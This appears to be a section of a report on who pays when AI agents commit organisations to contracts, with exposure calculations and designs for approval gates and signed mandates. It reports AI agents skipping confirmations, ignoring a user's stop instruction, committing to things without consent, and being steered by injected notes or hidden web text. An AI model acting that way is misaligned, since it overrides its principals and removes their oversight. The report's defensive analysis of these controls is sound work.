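Her chances would be better if the agent had ordered 36 alarm systems for a single room when it meant to order 36 months of monitoring. A supplier that had the floor plan would have reason to know that the quantity was wrong. The same reasoning might help a café whose agent orders industrial quantities from a wholesaler, but only if the wholesaler could tell that the quantity was absurd for that customer, and many cafés do buy thousands of napkins.

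A supplier may lose its contract if it has reason to think that the organisation would not want the order. Knowing that the buyer is using an AI agent is not enough, since UETA and the UNCITRAL model law both exist to make such contracts workable. If the agent writes that its owner permits only monthly contracts and then accepts a three-year one, a careful salesperson should stop and ask. A salesperson who hurries the order through would have difficulty claiming to have reasonably relied on the agent's acceptance.

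Suppliers may also find ways to exploit agents. Suppose the alarm company used website text hidden from people to tell AI agents that the 36-month plan was the only one available. The owner could then argue misrepresentation as well as mistake, without needing any new law about AI.

### Signatures, notaries and personal identification

The length of the alarm contract gives the owner one more argument. US states generally require a signed writing for a contract that cannot be performed within a year. UETA defines an electronic signature as something a person executes or adopts "with the intent to sign", and she can say that she adopted nothing. The Commissioners largely answer this by deriving the intention from her use of the machine. A court that attributes the click on "I agree" to the shop will probably attribute the signature to the shop too.

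She should still check whether the website allowed customers to save or print the terms. Under section 8 of UETA, a supplier that prevents this cannot enforce the record against the customer.

Some acts require a human being, whatever the contract rules are. The Commissioners let a notary sign electronically, but in their example the notary is in the room with the buyer, checks the buyer's identity and takes an oath. Many states now let the notary do this by video. An AI agent can prepare the document and book the appointment, but it cannot appear as the buyer or swear to anything.

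A director who is tired of approving things might give the agent her own login to a personal identification system, such as BankID, which kept Mona out of some Swedish services. The login would then connect every order to her, because under UETA, PINs and similar codes are standard evidence of who placed an order. Sharing the login may also break the identity service's rules. The supplier would believe that a named person had checked the document when nobody had.

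The E-SIGN Act generally guarantees that electronic notices are valid, but not those that cancel or terminate water, heat or power, according to the U.S. Code. An organisation whose agent manages its electricity account by email therefore still needs someone to check the post for these notices.

### Passing the loss to the developer

If the bookshop has to pay, its owner may want the agent's developer to reimburse her, but the developer's terms will probably prevent this. Dickinson Wright reports that the updated commercial terms of one of the biggest AI companies make the business customer "solely responsible" for mistakes by its AI. Such a clause determines whether the developer or the bookshop bears the loss. The alarm company never agreed to it and can still claim its money from the shop.

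The owner could look for a claim outside those terms. *Agentic AI Part II*, an article by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, predicts that US courts will draw on agency law, product liability and the contracts between the parties, but says it is unsettled who is responsible. Product liability is unlikely to help with an unwanted alarm, because it mainly covers injury and property damage, and US courts often refuse to extend it to purely financial losses. The UNCITRAL model law leaves claims against the system's provider to other law. A business should read the liability clause before it gives the agent a payment card, since a small customer can rarely change the clause afterwards.

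Lawsuits over purchasing agents have not settled whether a shopper has to pay for something the agent should not have ordered. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over an agent that shops on Amazon's website for its users, but that dispute concerns whether the agent may enter the website without Amazon's permission.

US Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill called the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It would create civil and criminal liability for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions if it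 knew, or had reason to know, what its agent could do. The same article reports that the federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop offences.

The bill could matter to a business whose agent breaks into a supplier's system to get a better price or cancel an order. It would not help the bookshop, because the shop's agent filled in a public form without hacking anything. MeriTalk reports no provision that would change when a contract forms or who has to pay under it.

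Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act is a separate proposal, despite the similar name. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) describes it as a discussion draft from June 2026 and connects it with the hope that independent agents will help people find good deals and avoid manipulative websites. A discussion draft has no legal force, so the alarm company's claim would still depend on ordinary contract law and the state's version of UETA.

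## What a signed contract costs over its term

If the alarm contract is valid, the bookshop's owner still needs to know what it will cost her to get out of it. A spending cap limits what an organisation's agent can pay, per purchase or in total. But the cap applies only when a payment is made, and most of the payments under a three-year contract fall due long after the agent signs it.

### From the first payment to the full debt

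An organisation's exposure is everything it will have paid by the time it is free of a contract, assuming it takes the cheaper way out:

exposure = D + min(S, X) + U

- D is the sums already due, whether or not the organisation has paid them.
- S is the cost of serving out the rest of the term.
- X is the charge for leaving now.
- U is the cost of undoing the arrangement, such as sending back equipment or repairing a wall.

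A hypothetical agent with a cap of $100 per purchase signs up for a service at $60 a month for 36 months. Each payment is within the cap, but the full term costs 36 × $60 = $2,160. A customer who leaves early still owes 75% of the remaining fees.

Suppose a manager finds the contract after month three and there is nothing to undo. The organisation owes $180 for those months and 75% of the other 33 payments:

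$180 + 0.75 × 33 × $60 = $180 + $1,485 = $1,665.

More generally, the exposure in dollars after m months is

60m + 0.75 × 60 × (36 − m) = 1,620 + 15m.

The cost of the contract is $1,620 on the day the agent signs, more than sixteen times the cap, and rises by only $15 a month after that. Finding the contract quickly therefore saves very little, so a check has to come before the agent signs.

Leaving after month three costs $495 less than staying to the end, but the organisation gives up 33 months of service. It should stay if the service is worth more than $15 a month to it.

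A $100 cap on total spending would block the second payment, but the organisation would still owe the money. *Important Terms and Conditions*, a small-business contract from the US security company ADT, lets ADT cancel if the customer stops paying and then demand the same charge as for leaving early. Outside California, the customer must also pay ADT's legal costs.

### The shop's lease

Andon Market's lease is a much larger example. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports a rent of $7,500 a month. The three-year term costs 36 × $7,500 = $270,000, or 2.7 times the $100,000 that Luna received. If the rent came out of Luna's account, thirteen payments would leave $2,500 and the fourteenth would fail, even if Luna spent nothing else.

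The founders, not Luna, signed the lease. Press reports do not give its exit terms, so leaving early might cost much less than $270,000, for example if the landlord found another tenant. But the shop's income was low relative to the rent. Good Morning America reported early sales of $2,000 and about $15,000 spent on stock.

Moneywise reports that Andon Labs' staff still approve significant purchases, but that check might miss a term contract with a small first payment.

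### Alarm contracts for small businesses

ADT's small-business form, dated May 2014, sets an initial term of three years. The contract then renews for a year at a time unless either side ends it at least 30 days before the anniversary. A customer who leaves during the initial term owes 90% of the remaining charges. ADT can raise its prices after the first year.

The current offer has the same term and the same percentage. According to ADT's *Business Security*, installation costs $99 and monitoring starts at $49.99 a month for 36 months. Before taxes and price rises, the full term costs $1,898.64. Leaving after month three costs

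$99 + $149.97 + $1,484.70 = $1,733.67.

The shop saves only $165 by leaving, so it should keep an unwanted alarm that is worth as little as $5 a month to it. Leaving may also create repair work, because the 2014 form lets ADT remove its equipment when the contract ends without repairing or redecorating the premises.

The form also requires the customer to confirm that it owns the premises or has the owner's express permission for the installation. An agent that accepts these terms for a shop in a rented building may be making a false statement if nobody has obtained the landlord's permission.

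Exit charges vary widely between contracts, even at the same company. ADT's *State Farm®* describes a business plan sold through the insurer State Farm, and ADT has a separate contract for households. Alert 360's *Legal Information* (2025) covers leased surveillance units, and the city of Everett, Washington, has published a security contract from Everon. The table applies each contract's exit charge to the invented service, with 33 months left at $60 a month.

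| Contract | Share of remaining charges due | Exit charge |
|---|---|---|
| ADT, State Farm business plan | None | $0 |
| ADT, households | 75% | $1,485 |
| ADT, small businesses | 90% | $1,782 |
| Alert 360, surveillance units | 100% | $1,980 |
| Everon, contract published by Everett | 100% | $1,980 |

The State Farm plan runs for 24 months, but its length hardly matters because the customer can leave without a charge. ADT's *Commercial Security* combines the 90% charge with a five-year term. The agreement also requires written approval from an authorised ADT manager, so ADT's salespeople cannot commit the company to five years on their own.

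### Fixed-price electricity in Sweden

For a fixed-price business contract, Vattenfall bases the exit charge on how far prices have fallen since the customer signed. Let p₀ be the contract price per kilowatt-hour, p₁ Vattenfall's current price for a similar contract over the remaining time, and Q the electricity it expects the customer to use in that time. If p₁ is lower than p₀, the charge is

X = (p₀ − p₁) × Q + 400 kronor.

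The customer pays nothing to leave the contract if the price has stayed the same or risen. Otherwise, a charge for leaving can apply even before the electricity supply has started.

Suppose a café has two years left on a contract at 0.80 kronor per kilowatt-hour and will use 48,000 kilowatt-hours in that time. The current price is 0.60 kronor. Leaving costs 0.20 × 48,000 + 400 = 10,000 kronor, and electricity at the new price costs another 28,800. Switching therefore costs 38,800 kronor in total, while staying costs 38,400. The exit charge cancels the whole saving from the lower price, so the café can gain by switching only if another supplier is cheaper than Vattenfall's current offer.

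However, a customer that moves out for good owes no exit charge, whereas ADT charges a shop that closes in its first year 90% of what remains on the contract. Mona's reported three-year contract with Vattenfall is probably fixed-price, since Vattenfall's ordinary variable-price contracts have no fixed term and either side can end them with a month's notice. If so, Andon Labs could close the café and move out without paying for unused electricity.

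Unless the customer cancels at least a month before the term ends, the contract renews for up to twelve months at prices that Vattenfall announces 60 to 90 days before the end of the term. By then the agent may run on a different model, as Mona already does, so the record of the contract must remain available after the model changes.

Energiföretagen Sverige, Sweden's energy trade association, publishes standard terms for selling electricity to businesses, *Allmänna avtalsvillkor för försäljning av el som används i näringsverksamhet* (2026). If a small business leaves a fixed-price contract early, these terms let the supplier charge no more than its direct financial loss. A business counts as small if it has fewer than 50 workers and either its turnover or its balance sheet is at most €10 million. Before the contract begins, the supplier must explain how long it runs, whether it renews and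 how the exit charge is calculated. An agent therefore has most of the information it needs to work out how much the organisation could owe before it orders.

If a spending cap blocks a payment for electricity, the supplier can demand the money, wait at least 15 days, and then have the power cut off.

### Rights that only consumers have

EU law gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most contracts made online or by phone, but it defines a consumer as a person acting outside their trade or profession. A café that orders electricity for its business has no such right. The Swedish standard terms for electricity sales also separate consumers from businesses. The consumer version, *Allmänna avtalsvillkor för försäljning av el till konsument*, which the association Energiföretagen Sverige agreed with the national consumer agency, does not apply to businesses.

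The US Federal Trade Commission's Cooling-Off Rule gives buyers three business days to cancel certain sales made at home or at temporary premises. It covers only purchases for personal, family or household use, so a shop cannot rely on it for business purchases. It also excludes orders placed entirely online.

Consumers can also get better renewal terms than businesses. ADT's household contract renews for 30 days at a time, with no exit charge during those renewals, while its small-business contract renews for a year. Some US states regulate automatic renewal in business contracts, so a shop that misses its cancellation date should check the local law before paying for another year.

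A supplier can choose to offer a business a trial period, but the customer has to read the conditions. ADT advertises a six-month money-back guarantee that applies only after ADT has tried and failed to fix a fault in the system, so a shop that never wanted an alarm could not use the guarantee.

### How agents choose between offers

Exit charges range from nothing to the full balance, so an organisation needs an agent that compares offers before it signs. Mona reportedly chose its electricity supplier without comparing prices, and there is some experimental evidence that other agents also accept offers too early.

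Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft. Agents acting for customers searched for restaurants or contractors, exchanged messages with agents acting for the businesses, and paid for one of the proposals they received. The researchers scored each purchase as

utility = value × fit − price,

where fit is 1 if the purchase met all the customer's requirements and 0 if it did not.

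Agents chose the first proposal they received 60–100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely chose the third. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for businesses that answer quickly, but the advantage was only 4.5-fold in the mildest case, where GPT-4.1 chose contractors and took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. The stronger models had no similar preference for the business at the top of the search results, so the problem was mainly that they did not wait for other offers.

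When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. Bansal and colleagues think the design of their market may have contributed to this.

These models are now at least a year old. The study also does not measure how agents weigh contract terms, because the purchases were single orders with no renewal or exit charge. Shimizu and colleagues' later shopping test comes a little closer because it included non-returnable clothes, which agents with permissive instructions seldom held back from buying.

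An agent could get the best possible Microsoft score and still sign a bad contract, because the score counts only the price. Suppose one alarm costs $55 a month for 36 months, with an exit charge of 90% of the remaining payments, and another costs $65 a month and can be cancelled at any time. An agent that compares monthly prices will choose the first. If the shop leaves after m months, it will have paid a total of 1,782 + 5.5m dollars for the first alarm or 65m dollars for the second. The second is cheaper unless the shop keeps its alarm for at least 30 months, so a new shop that may not last that long should pay the extra $10 a month.

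### What a reversed order costs the supplier

Exposure measures only the organisation's losses, but the supplier may also lose money when an organisation backs out of an agent's order. ADT takes $200 off a $299 installation for a business that signs for 36 months, and customers who sign its 2014 form agree that ADT relied on the three-year commitment. If a customer leaves early and never pays the exit charge, ADT has given the discount without getting three years of business in return.

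Exit charges are meant to recover such losses, but some look too high. With 33 months left on the current offer, ADT can collect $1,484.70 even though it no longer has to monitor the alarm, and the discount accounts for only $200 of that. ADT has other costs, such as finding the customer and sending the installer, but it keeps ownership of the professionally installed system. ADT states in its form that the charge is not a penalty, but US courts can still examine whether it is one. Vattenfall's charge, by contrast, is based on a price difference that the supplier might actually lose.

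Cancelled appointments are harder to price. ADT's form allows it to charge for a visit that the customer cancels less than 24 hours before dispatch. A customer who cancels two days ahead pays nothing, even if ADT cannot fill the slot. Suppliers also don't usually charge for the time they spend on messages like Mona's "EMERGENCY" emails. They have to absorb that cost or pass it on to other customers through higher prices.

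Suppliers that deal with many reversed orders could also ask for more money in advance. The Swedish standard terms already let a supplier demand up to six months' estimated charges as security from a business that seems unlikely to pay, and ADT may require a deposit. Larger advance payments would make a spending cap more useful, because an agent that had to pay six months' charges upfront would be more likely to reach its limit before the contract took effect.

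## Limits and approvals inside the organisation

A spending cap only controls what an agent pays, so an organisation also needs other limits to control what the agent signs. It can restrict the card, the suppliers, the kinds of contract or how long a permission lasts, and it can require a person to approve some orders. A limit is much weaker when it relies on the agent to follow it, as a newspaper columnist found when he used an agent to look for cheap eggs.

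### Eggs for $31.43

Operator was an early OpenAI agent that worked in its own web browser. In *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (The Washington Post, 2025), Geoffrey Fowler describes asking it to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. He logged it in to grocery delivery services without thinking about the credit cards he had saved there. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, which had a $20 minimum order, and then moved on to Instacart. Fowler walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him that he had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, plus $18.24 in fees and a tip.

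According to OpenAI, Operator was supposed to get the user's confirmation before any significant or irreversible action, including a purchase. The company told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake. Operator did stop when it needed a password, because it could not continue without one. The confirmation seems to have depended on the model recognising when to ask, since OpenAI promised better detection of such cases.

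One purchase by an old product does not show how often current agents skip a confirmation. But Yan cites a more recent case in which a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. An organisation should therefore put its important limits in software that the agent cannot override.

### Cards, caps and supplier lists

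Some card companies issue card numbers that work for only one payment or with only one merchant. A single-use number stops a supplier from charging again, for example after a free trial. A merchant-locked number allows repeat charges from one supplier, such as the internet provider, but doesn't work anywhere else.

Restricting the agent's card does not change what the organisation owes. If the agent pays the first month of a three-year alarm contract with a single-use card, the second charge fails, but the organisation still owes the remaining payments. A restricted card would not have helped Fowler, because he had already saved ordinary cards with the grocery services. An organisation that issues restricted cards also has to remove the ordinary ones from every account its agent can access.

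Luna's cap of about $100,000 limited how much Andon Labs could lose through direct spending. But NBC News reported that Luna also signed the shop up for rubbish collection and an ADT security system. The first payment for either would have been tiny compared with the cap.

A cap works better on exposure, the full cost of getting free of a contract. For ADT's current 36-month offer, with its 90% exit charge, the exposure on the day of signing is

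$99 + 0.9 × 36 × $49.99 = $1,718.68.

A $500 cap on each payment would allow this contract, but a $500 cap on exposure would block it. Neither cap would prevent a commitment that costs no money, such as agreeing to a delivery at five in the morning. An agent can also stay under a cap on single orders by placing ten small ones, intentionally or not, so the organisation needs a cap on the weekly total too.

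A supplier allow-list names the companies that the agent may order from. It would have stopped Luna from trying to hire a painter in Afghanistan, and it gives some protection against fraudulent shops. It does not prevent a bad order from an approved supplier, such as 6,000 napkins from the usual wholesaler. Exit charges can vary widely between one company's plans, as ADT's do, so the list should sometimes name particular plans. Somebody also has to keep the list up to date, because the agent cannot switch to a cheaper supplier until that supplier is added.

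### Drafts that a person signs

The agent can compare the offers, fill in the order form and save a draft, which a person then reads and submits with their own login. If the agent has no login or email account that can place the order, it cannot commit the organisation, however it interprets its instructions. Mona worked roughly this way by accident whenever an authority required BankID.

Having a person sign contracts that the agent drafts protects the organisation only if the signer reads the draft and it contains what they need to know. An alarm contract looks harmless if the agent gives the monthly price and leaves out the exit charge. The organisation can require every draft to include the cost of the full term, the exit charge, the last date for cancelling and the next best offer. Reading drafts takes time, so this arrangement suits rare, expensive orders better than routine, cheap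 ones such as bin bags.

### A gate between the agent and the supplier

An approval gate holds an order until a person approves it. It has to run outside the model, in software that every order passes through. Yan built a prototype that sits between an agent and its tools. When the agent calls a tool, for example to make a payment, the software looks up the user's rule for that kind of action and then forwards the call, blocks it or asks the user.

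The prototype used a language model to sort tools by their names and descriptions, and it often had trouble working out what a tool did. In a simulation, the software failed to block 14% of the tools in categories the user had forbidden, and it blocked 4% of the tools in other categories. Yan considers this sorting too unreliable to serve as a security boundary by itself. A shop with a dozen regular suppliers can avoid much of the problem by having a person record, once, what kind of commitment each plan creates.

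A gate also covers only the routes connected to it. Luna had email and a phone system as well as a bank account. If the gate checks only card payments, the agent can still accept a quote by email or offer someone a job.

Each approval should apply to one exact order. Suppose a manager approves a monthly alarm plan at $65, but the offer changes to a 36-month contract at $55 a month before the agent checks out. The approval gate should treat this as a new order and require a new approval.

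Checking orders one at a time can still miss a problem that builds up over several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. A malicious note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send. The request seems fine by itself because the user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name looks ordinary. The researchers' software traces where the file's contents came from. When it could block requests, the rate of violations that took effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. The same problem arises in purchasing when a series of small orders adds up to something the manager would have refused.

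A company that buys a finished agent may be unable to add an approval gate itself. *“Rogue” AI Agents*, a note by the law firm Hunton, advises customers to ask what human review applies to sensitive actions and to require approval gates in the contract.

### A register, and permissions that expire

A register of open commitments lists everything the organisation still owes or has promised, and is stored outside the model's context window. The entry for an alarm contract would give the monthly charge, the exit charge, the cancellation date and the person responsible. If a three-year contract starts on 1 March 2027 and needs 30 days' notice, the last day to cancel is 30 January 2030. A reminder before that date should go to a person as well as the agent.

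A contract register does not prevent bad contracts, and it helps only with contracts that have been entered. The gate should therefore enter each order in the register before releasing it. If the agent also has to search the register before it buys anything, it is less likely to place a duplicate order.

An agent's old permissions can also allow actions that its current instructions forbid. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. If the user gave the agent access to the shop weeks earlier, that access may still allow a checkout, and the shop cannot see the new instruction. Luitel suggests limits for each task, such as 15 minutes of searching with no purchases. The organisation can put similar limits in a mandate, a cryptographically signed record that suppliers can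 check.

Luna needed to arrange internet, rubbish collection and an alarm only once, so its permission to sign up for services could have ended when the shop opened. That would not have affected contracts it had already signed, and a three-year contract signed on the last day of the permission would still run for three years. Expiry can also do harm if the agent loses the access it needs to cancel a service, so permission to cancel should last as long as the service does.

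### Permissions by kind and amount

Permissions should depend on the kind of commitment as well as the amount, because a $50 alarm payment and a $50 candle order can leave a shop with very different debts. The table below sets out permissions for an invented small shop. The gate releases an order once the manager approves it, but if the manager has to sign, the agent only prepares the draft.

| Kind of commitment | Agent acts alone | Manager approves first | Manager signs |
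|---|---|---|---|
| One-off purchase | Up to $100, if the shop can return it | Other purchases up to $1,000 | Over $1,000 |
| Appointment that needs a person | A free hold, or a visit that the person has confirmed | Any other visit | Not needed |
| Subscription | Up to $30 a month, if the shop can cancel monthly | Others up to $200 a month | Over $200 a month |
| Term contract | Never | Exposure up to $500 | Exposure over $500 |
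| Account opening | Free, with no card saved and no credit | Accounts with a fee or a saved card | Accounts that offer credit |
| Hiring | Never | Never | Always |

If an order fits several rows, the strictest result applies. The amounts depend on the shop's budget, and a hospital would choose different ones. Hiring always needs the manager's approval because one message can oblige the shop to pay wages.

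Luna's router delivery was an appointment that needed Leah Stamm, and Luna had not asked her. Under the table's rules, Luna could have held the Sunday slot if cancellation was free, but could not have confirmed the visit until Stamm agreed. If AT&T offered no free hold, the order would have gone to the manager, who could have seen that the visit was at 8 a.m. on a Sunday. The internet service itself counts as a subscription or a term contract, depending on the plan.

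The alarm contract needs the manager's signature because its exposure on ADT's current terms is $1,718.68, more than three times the limit for approval alone. A plan with a fixed term but no exit charge would usually need only the manager's approval, because the shop could leave early at little cost.

Mona's reported three-year electricity contract is harder to classify. If it has a fixed price, Vattenfall's exit charge depends on later prices, so the charge is unknown on the day of signing. Suppose the café uses 24,000 kilowatt-hours a year. If the price dropped by 0.20 kronor per kilowatt-hour soon after signing, leaving would cost about 0.20 × 72,000 + 400 = 14,800 kronor, or roughly $1,400. The gate should use a pessimistic figure when the real one is unknown, so this contract also needs a signature. The manager might have signed it anyway, but a draft with a blank space for the next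 best offer would have shown that Mona had not compared prices.

The gate's logic fits in a few lines. The three levels, from loosest to strictest, are ALONE, APPROVE and SIGN.

```
check(order):
    level = ALONE
    for each commitment in order:
        if its kind or exposure is unknown:
            level = SIGN
        else:
            level = stricter of (level, table result)
    if order would exceed the weekly cap:
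        level = stricter of (level, APPROVE)

    if the agent's permission has expired:
        block order
    else if level is SIGN:
        save draft for manager
    else if level is APPROVE and manager has not approved this exact order:
        hold order and ask manager
    else:
        add order to register
        send order
```

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a similar gate. It first applies rules that forbid dangerous actions, then rules that allow low-risk ones, and a person decides everything else. It sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do. If the categories are too coarse, the gate blocks safe actions, and if they are too fine, they take a lot of time to maintain. The six rows are coarse so that a shop manager can remember them.

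### Thoughtworks' framework

Thoughtworks, the consultancy, proposes a broader scheme called the Agentic Scope of Authority Framework. It uses Andon Labs' shop as a warning of what happens without one. A named executive, the "designated principal", is accountable for the agent. People write the agent's core mandate, for example to buy eco-friendly office supplies within Western Europe. The platform pauses any negotiation above a set amount, $10,000 in Thoughtworks' example, until a supervisor signs off. Spending caps, kill switches and a scan for forbidden contract terms operate automatically.

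Naming an executive is sensible because someone has to receive each request for approval. Thoughtworks also notes that suppliers may expect an agent called "VP of Procurement" to have more authority than one called "Junior Clerk", so a modest title reduces the risk from apparent authority.

The $10,000 threshold is less useful for a small business, because the full cost of five of ADT's three-year contracts would fall below it. The scan for forbidden terms could catch these contracts if the organisation added long exit charges to the list. Thoughtworks' examples of forbidden terms are unlimited liability, foreign arbitration and giving away intellectual property. The company sells help building these controls, and its article reports no test of how well they work.

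### When asking is worth the interruption

An organisation can set the table's thresholds with a short calculation. Let p be the chance that it does not want a commitment, L the loss it cannot recover if the agent goes ahead, and c the cost of asking. Going ahead without asking loses p × L on average. Asking costs c, and if the manager always spots an unwanted order, it avoids that loss. So the agent should ask if

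p × L > c.

If a manager paid $36 an hour takes five minutes to approve an order, asking costs $3. Suppose the organisation does not want 5% of the agent's orders. For a contract with a $1,485 exit charge, such as the invented one at $60 a month, the expected loss is 0.05 × $1,485, or about $74, so the agent should ask. A $20 item that the shop can return might put $5 at risk, an expected loss of $0.25, so asking would cost twelve times as much as it saved.

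Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, trace this kind of reasoning to Eric Horvitz's work on single decisions. Their model covers tasks with many steps, where an early mistake can spoil every later step, and places checks to minimise the expected total time. In a study with 48 people, checks during the task reduced the time by 13.54% compared with one check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. In the model, the agent can redo its work after a correction, but in practice it often cannot redo an order that has reached a supplier, so at least one check has to come before the agent places the order.

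L should also include the supplier's losses. If a supplier loses $150 on a wasted visit and charges no fee, an organisation that counts only its own money has no reason to ask. Counting the $150 gives an expected loss of $7.50, which is enough to justify asking. Willison's rule for such experiments would require a human check whatever the result.

### The agent's estimate of the chance

One objection is that the agent is badly placed to estimate p. An agent about to order an alarm has usually concluded that the shop wants one, so it will put p near zero even when it has misunderstood its instructions, which is when asking would help most.

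Fixed classes of order remove the need to estimate what the manager wants. The table never allows the agent to sign a term contract alone, however confident it is. The gate only has to check whether an order is a term contract, and a person can verify that by reading the terms. A model's estimate of what the manager wants is much harder to verify.

The organisation needs an estimate of p when it sets up the classes, but often a very rough one will do. Asking is worthwhile if p is greater than c / L, which is 0.2% for the $1,485 exit charge and 60% for the returnable item. Few organisations could be confident that fewer than one in 500 of the long contracts their agent might sign would be unwanted, so asking is usually worthwhile for those. It is not worthwhile for the returnable item, because an agent should not be buying anything if 60% of its purchases are unwanted.

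For a loss of $200 the threshold is 1.5%, and here the organisation may not know whether asking is worthwhile. It can start by asking every time and relax the rule later if the manager keeps saying yes, though the manager may be approving orders without reading them. Fixed classes delay good orders as well as bad ones, so an excellent electricity offer might expire while it waits for a signature.

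### How carefully people approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the programming agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. In a more worrying controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers and replaced one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

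Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most requests with that automated check. The testers were judging computer commands, and they were not working on their own projects. A manager who reads "36 months, $1,718.68 to leave" and will have to pay the bill would probably do better. An automated check might help with contracts too, but these figures don't measure how well it would work.

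People who get too many approval requests may switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval was a factor in 80, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do.

In Yan's experiment, the agent's unrequested actions included adding $12 travel insurance and buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Among participants who decided on each action individually, 35.3% approved the insurance and 32.4% approved the lounge pass. Of the 35 who wrote standing rules, 31 chose "ask" for spending, and 61.3% of them then approved each purchase.

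Yan can't explain the difference, and the 31 may have differed from the other participants. But Yan warns against treating "ask" as a neutral compromise between allowing and forbidding, because people often say yes when the request comes. An organisation that knows it doesn't want its agent to take out loans should forbid them outright.

People make better decisions about requests that give more information. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, in office tasks that included procurement. Half of the requests broke the user's restrictions. Each volunteer saw the requests in one of four versions.

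| What the request showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

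The difference between the last two versions could be due to chance, but the exact details and the original restriction are easy to include. Even with the slowest version, volunteers took well under the five minutes allowed in the calculation above, although they were reading a short scenario and a manager would need longer to read a real contract.

Managers could also approve a plan instead of each step. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. The difference suggests that people do read the plans, although plans may also contain more to disagree with. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems in which users make a single decision on a whole plan. A shop manager could approve "internet for up to $60 a month, no fixed term, installed on a weekday when staff are in".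 The gate would release an order that met all those conditions and hold any other.

Some users already check an agent's work mainly when it affects other people. An engineer interviewed in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses automatic approval for all his own coding, but checks the agent's work himself when it reviews a colleague's code.

If a manager catches only a fraction q of unwanted orders, asking saves q × p × L. At the testers' overall rate of 13.6%, asking about the $1,485 alarm contract saves about $10, which is more than the $3 it costs. At the 5% rate after 50 requests, it saves $3.71. A shop that makes its manager approve every box of napkins therefore gets very little protection from the manager's review of the alarm contract.

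## Proving an agent's authority to the supplier

Suppliers cannot see an organisation's approval step. An alarm company that receives an online order from a bookshop can't tell whether the manager or an AI agent filled in the form, or whether anyone at the shop approved the order. The law may still hold the shop to the contract, for example through apparent authority, but most suppliers would rather sell to a willing customer than have to enforce the contract in court.

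Before accepting an agent's order, a careful supplier would want to know:

- which organisation the order comes from, and whether the person who authorised it can commit that organisation;
- which agent placed it;
- what the agent may agree to;
- when its permission ends; and
- whether the organisation has withdrawn the permission early.

The organisation also benefits from providing this information, because a supplier that knows the agent may only sign contracts of up to one month will struggle to enforce a three-year contract.

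### Google's signed mandates

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard that lets an agent use digital signatures to show a seller what its user has approved, in September 2025. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if someone has changed the signed text.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two types of signed mandate. A Checkout Mandate goes to the seller and covers what the agent may buy. A Payment Mandate goes to the companies that handle the money and covers how the agent may pay. Each can be open or closed. An open mandate sets conditions, such as a list of acceptable sellers, before the agent has found anything to buy. A closed mandate covers one exact order. Older articles may use different names. According to FARIGATE, whose software checks mandates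 for sellers, press coverage of the first version described Intent, Cart and Payment mandates.

The specification treats the agent as a potential attacker. The screen where the user approves a mandate, called the trusted surface, and every check of a mandate must therefore run on ordinary code without a language model. Such code cannot be talked into ignoring a price limit in the way that reporters talked Claudius into giving away its stock.

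The agent still drafts the mandate that the user signs. If the agent has misunderstood its task, the user has to notice the mistake on the approval screen.

AP2 is at an early stage. According to its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, work on the specification is moving to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. The sample agents use mock payment services, and the documentation describes fully delegated shopping as something for the near future.

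### Who signs what

Suppose the bookshop's owner wants a router for at most $120 but doesn't want to wait for one to come into stock. With AP2, the purchase would go like this:

1. The agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate, which lists two acceptable routers and two sellers, and an open Payment Mandate with the $120 limit.
2. A wallet app on the owner's phone shows her both drafts. She approves them with her fingerprint, and the app signs them with her key. Both contain the agent's public key, so another agent cannot use them.
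3. That night, the agent finds one of the routers for $110. The seller signs a checkout with the item and the price.
4. The agent signs a closed version of each mandate with its own key. Both contain a hash of the seller's checkout, a short code that would change if anybody altered the order.
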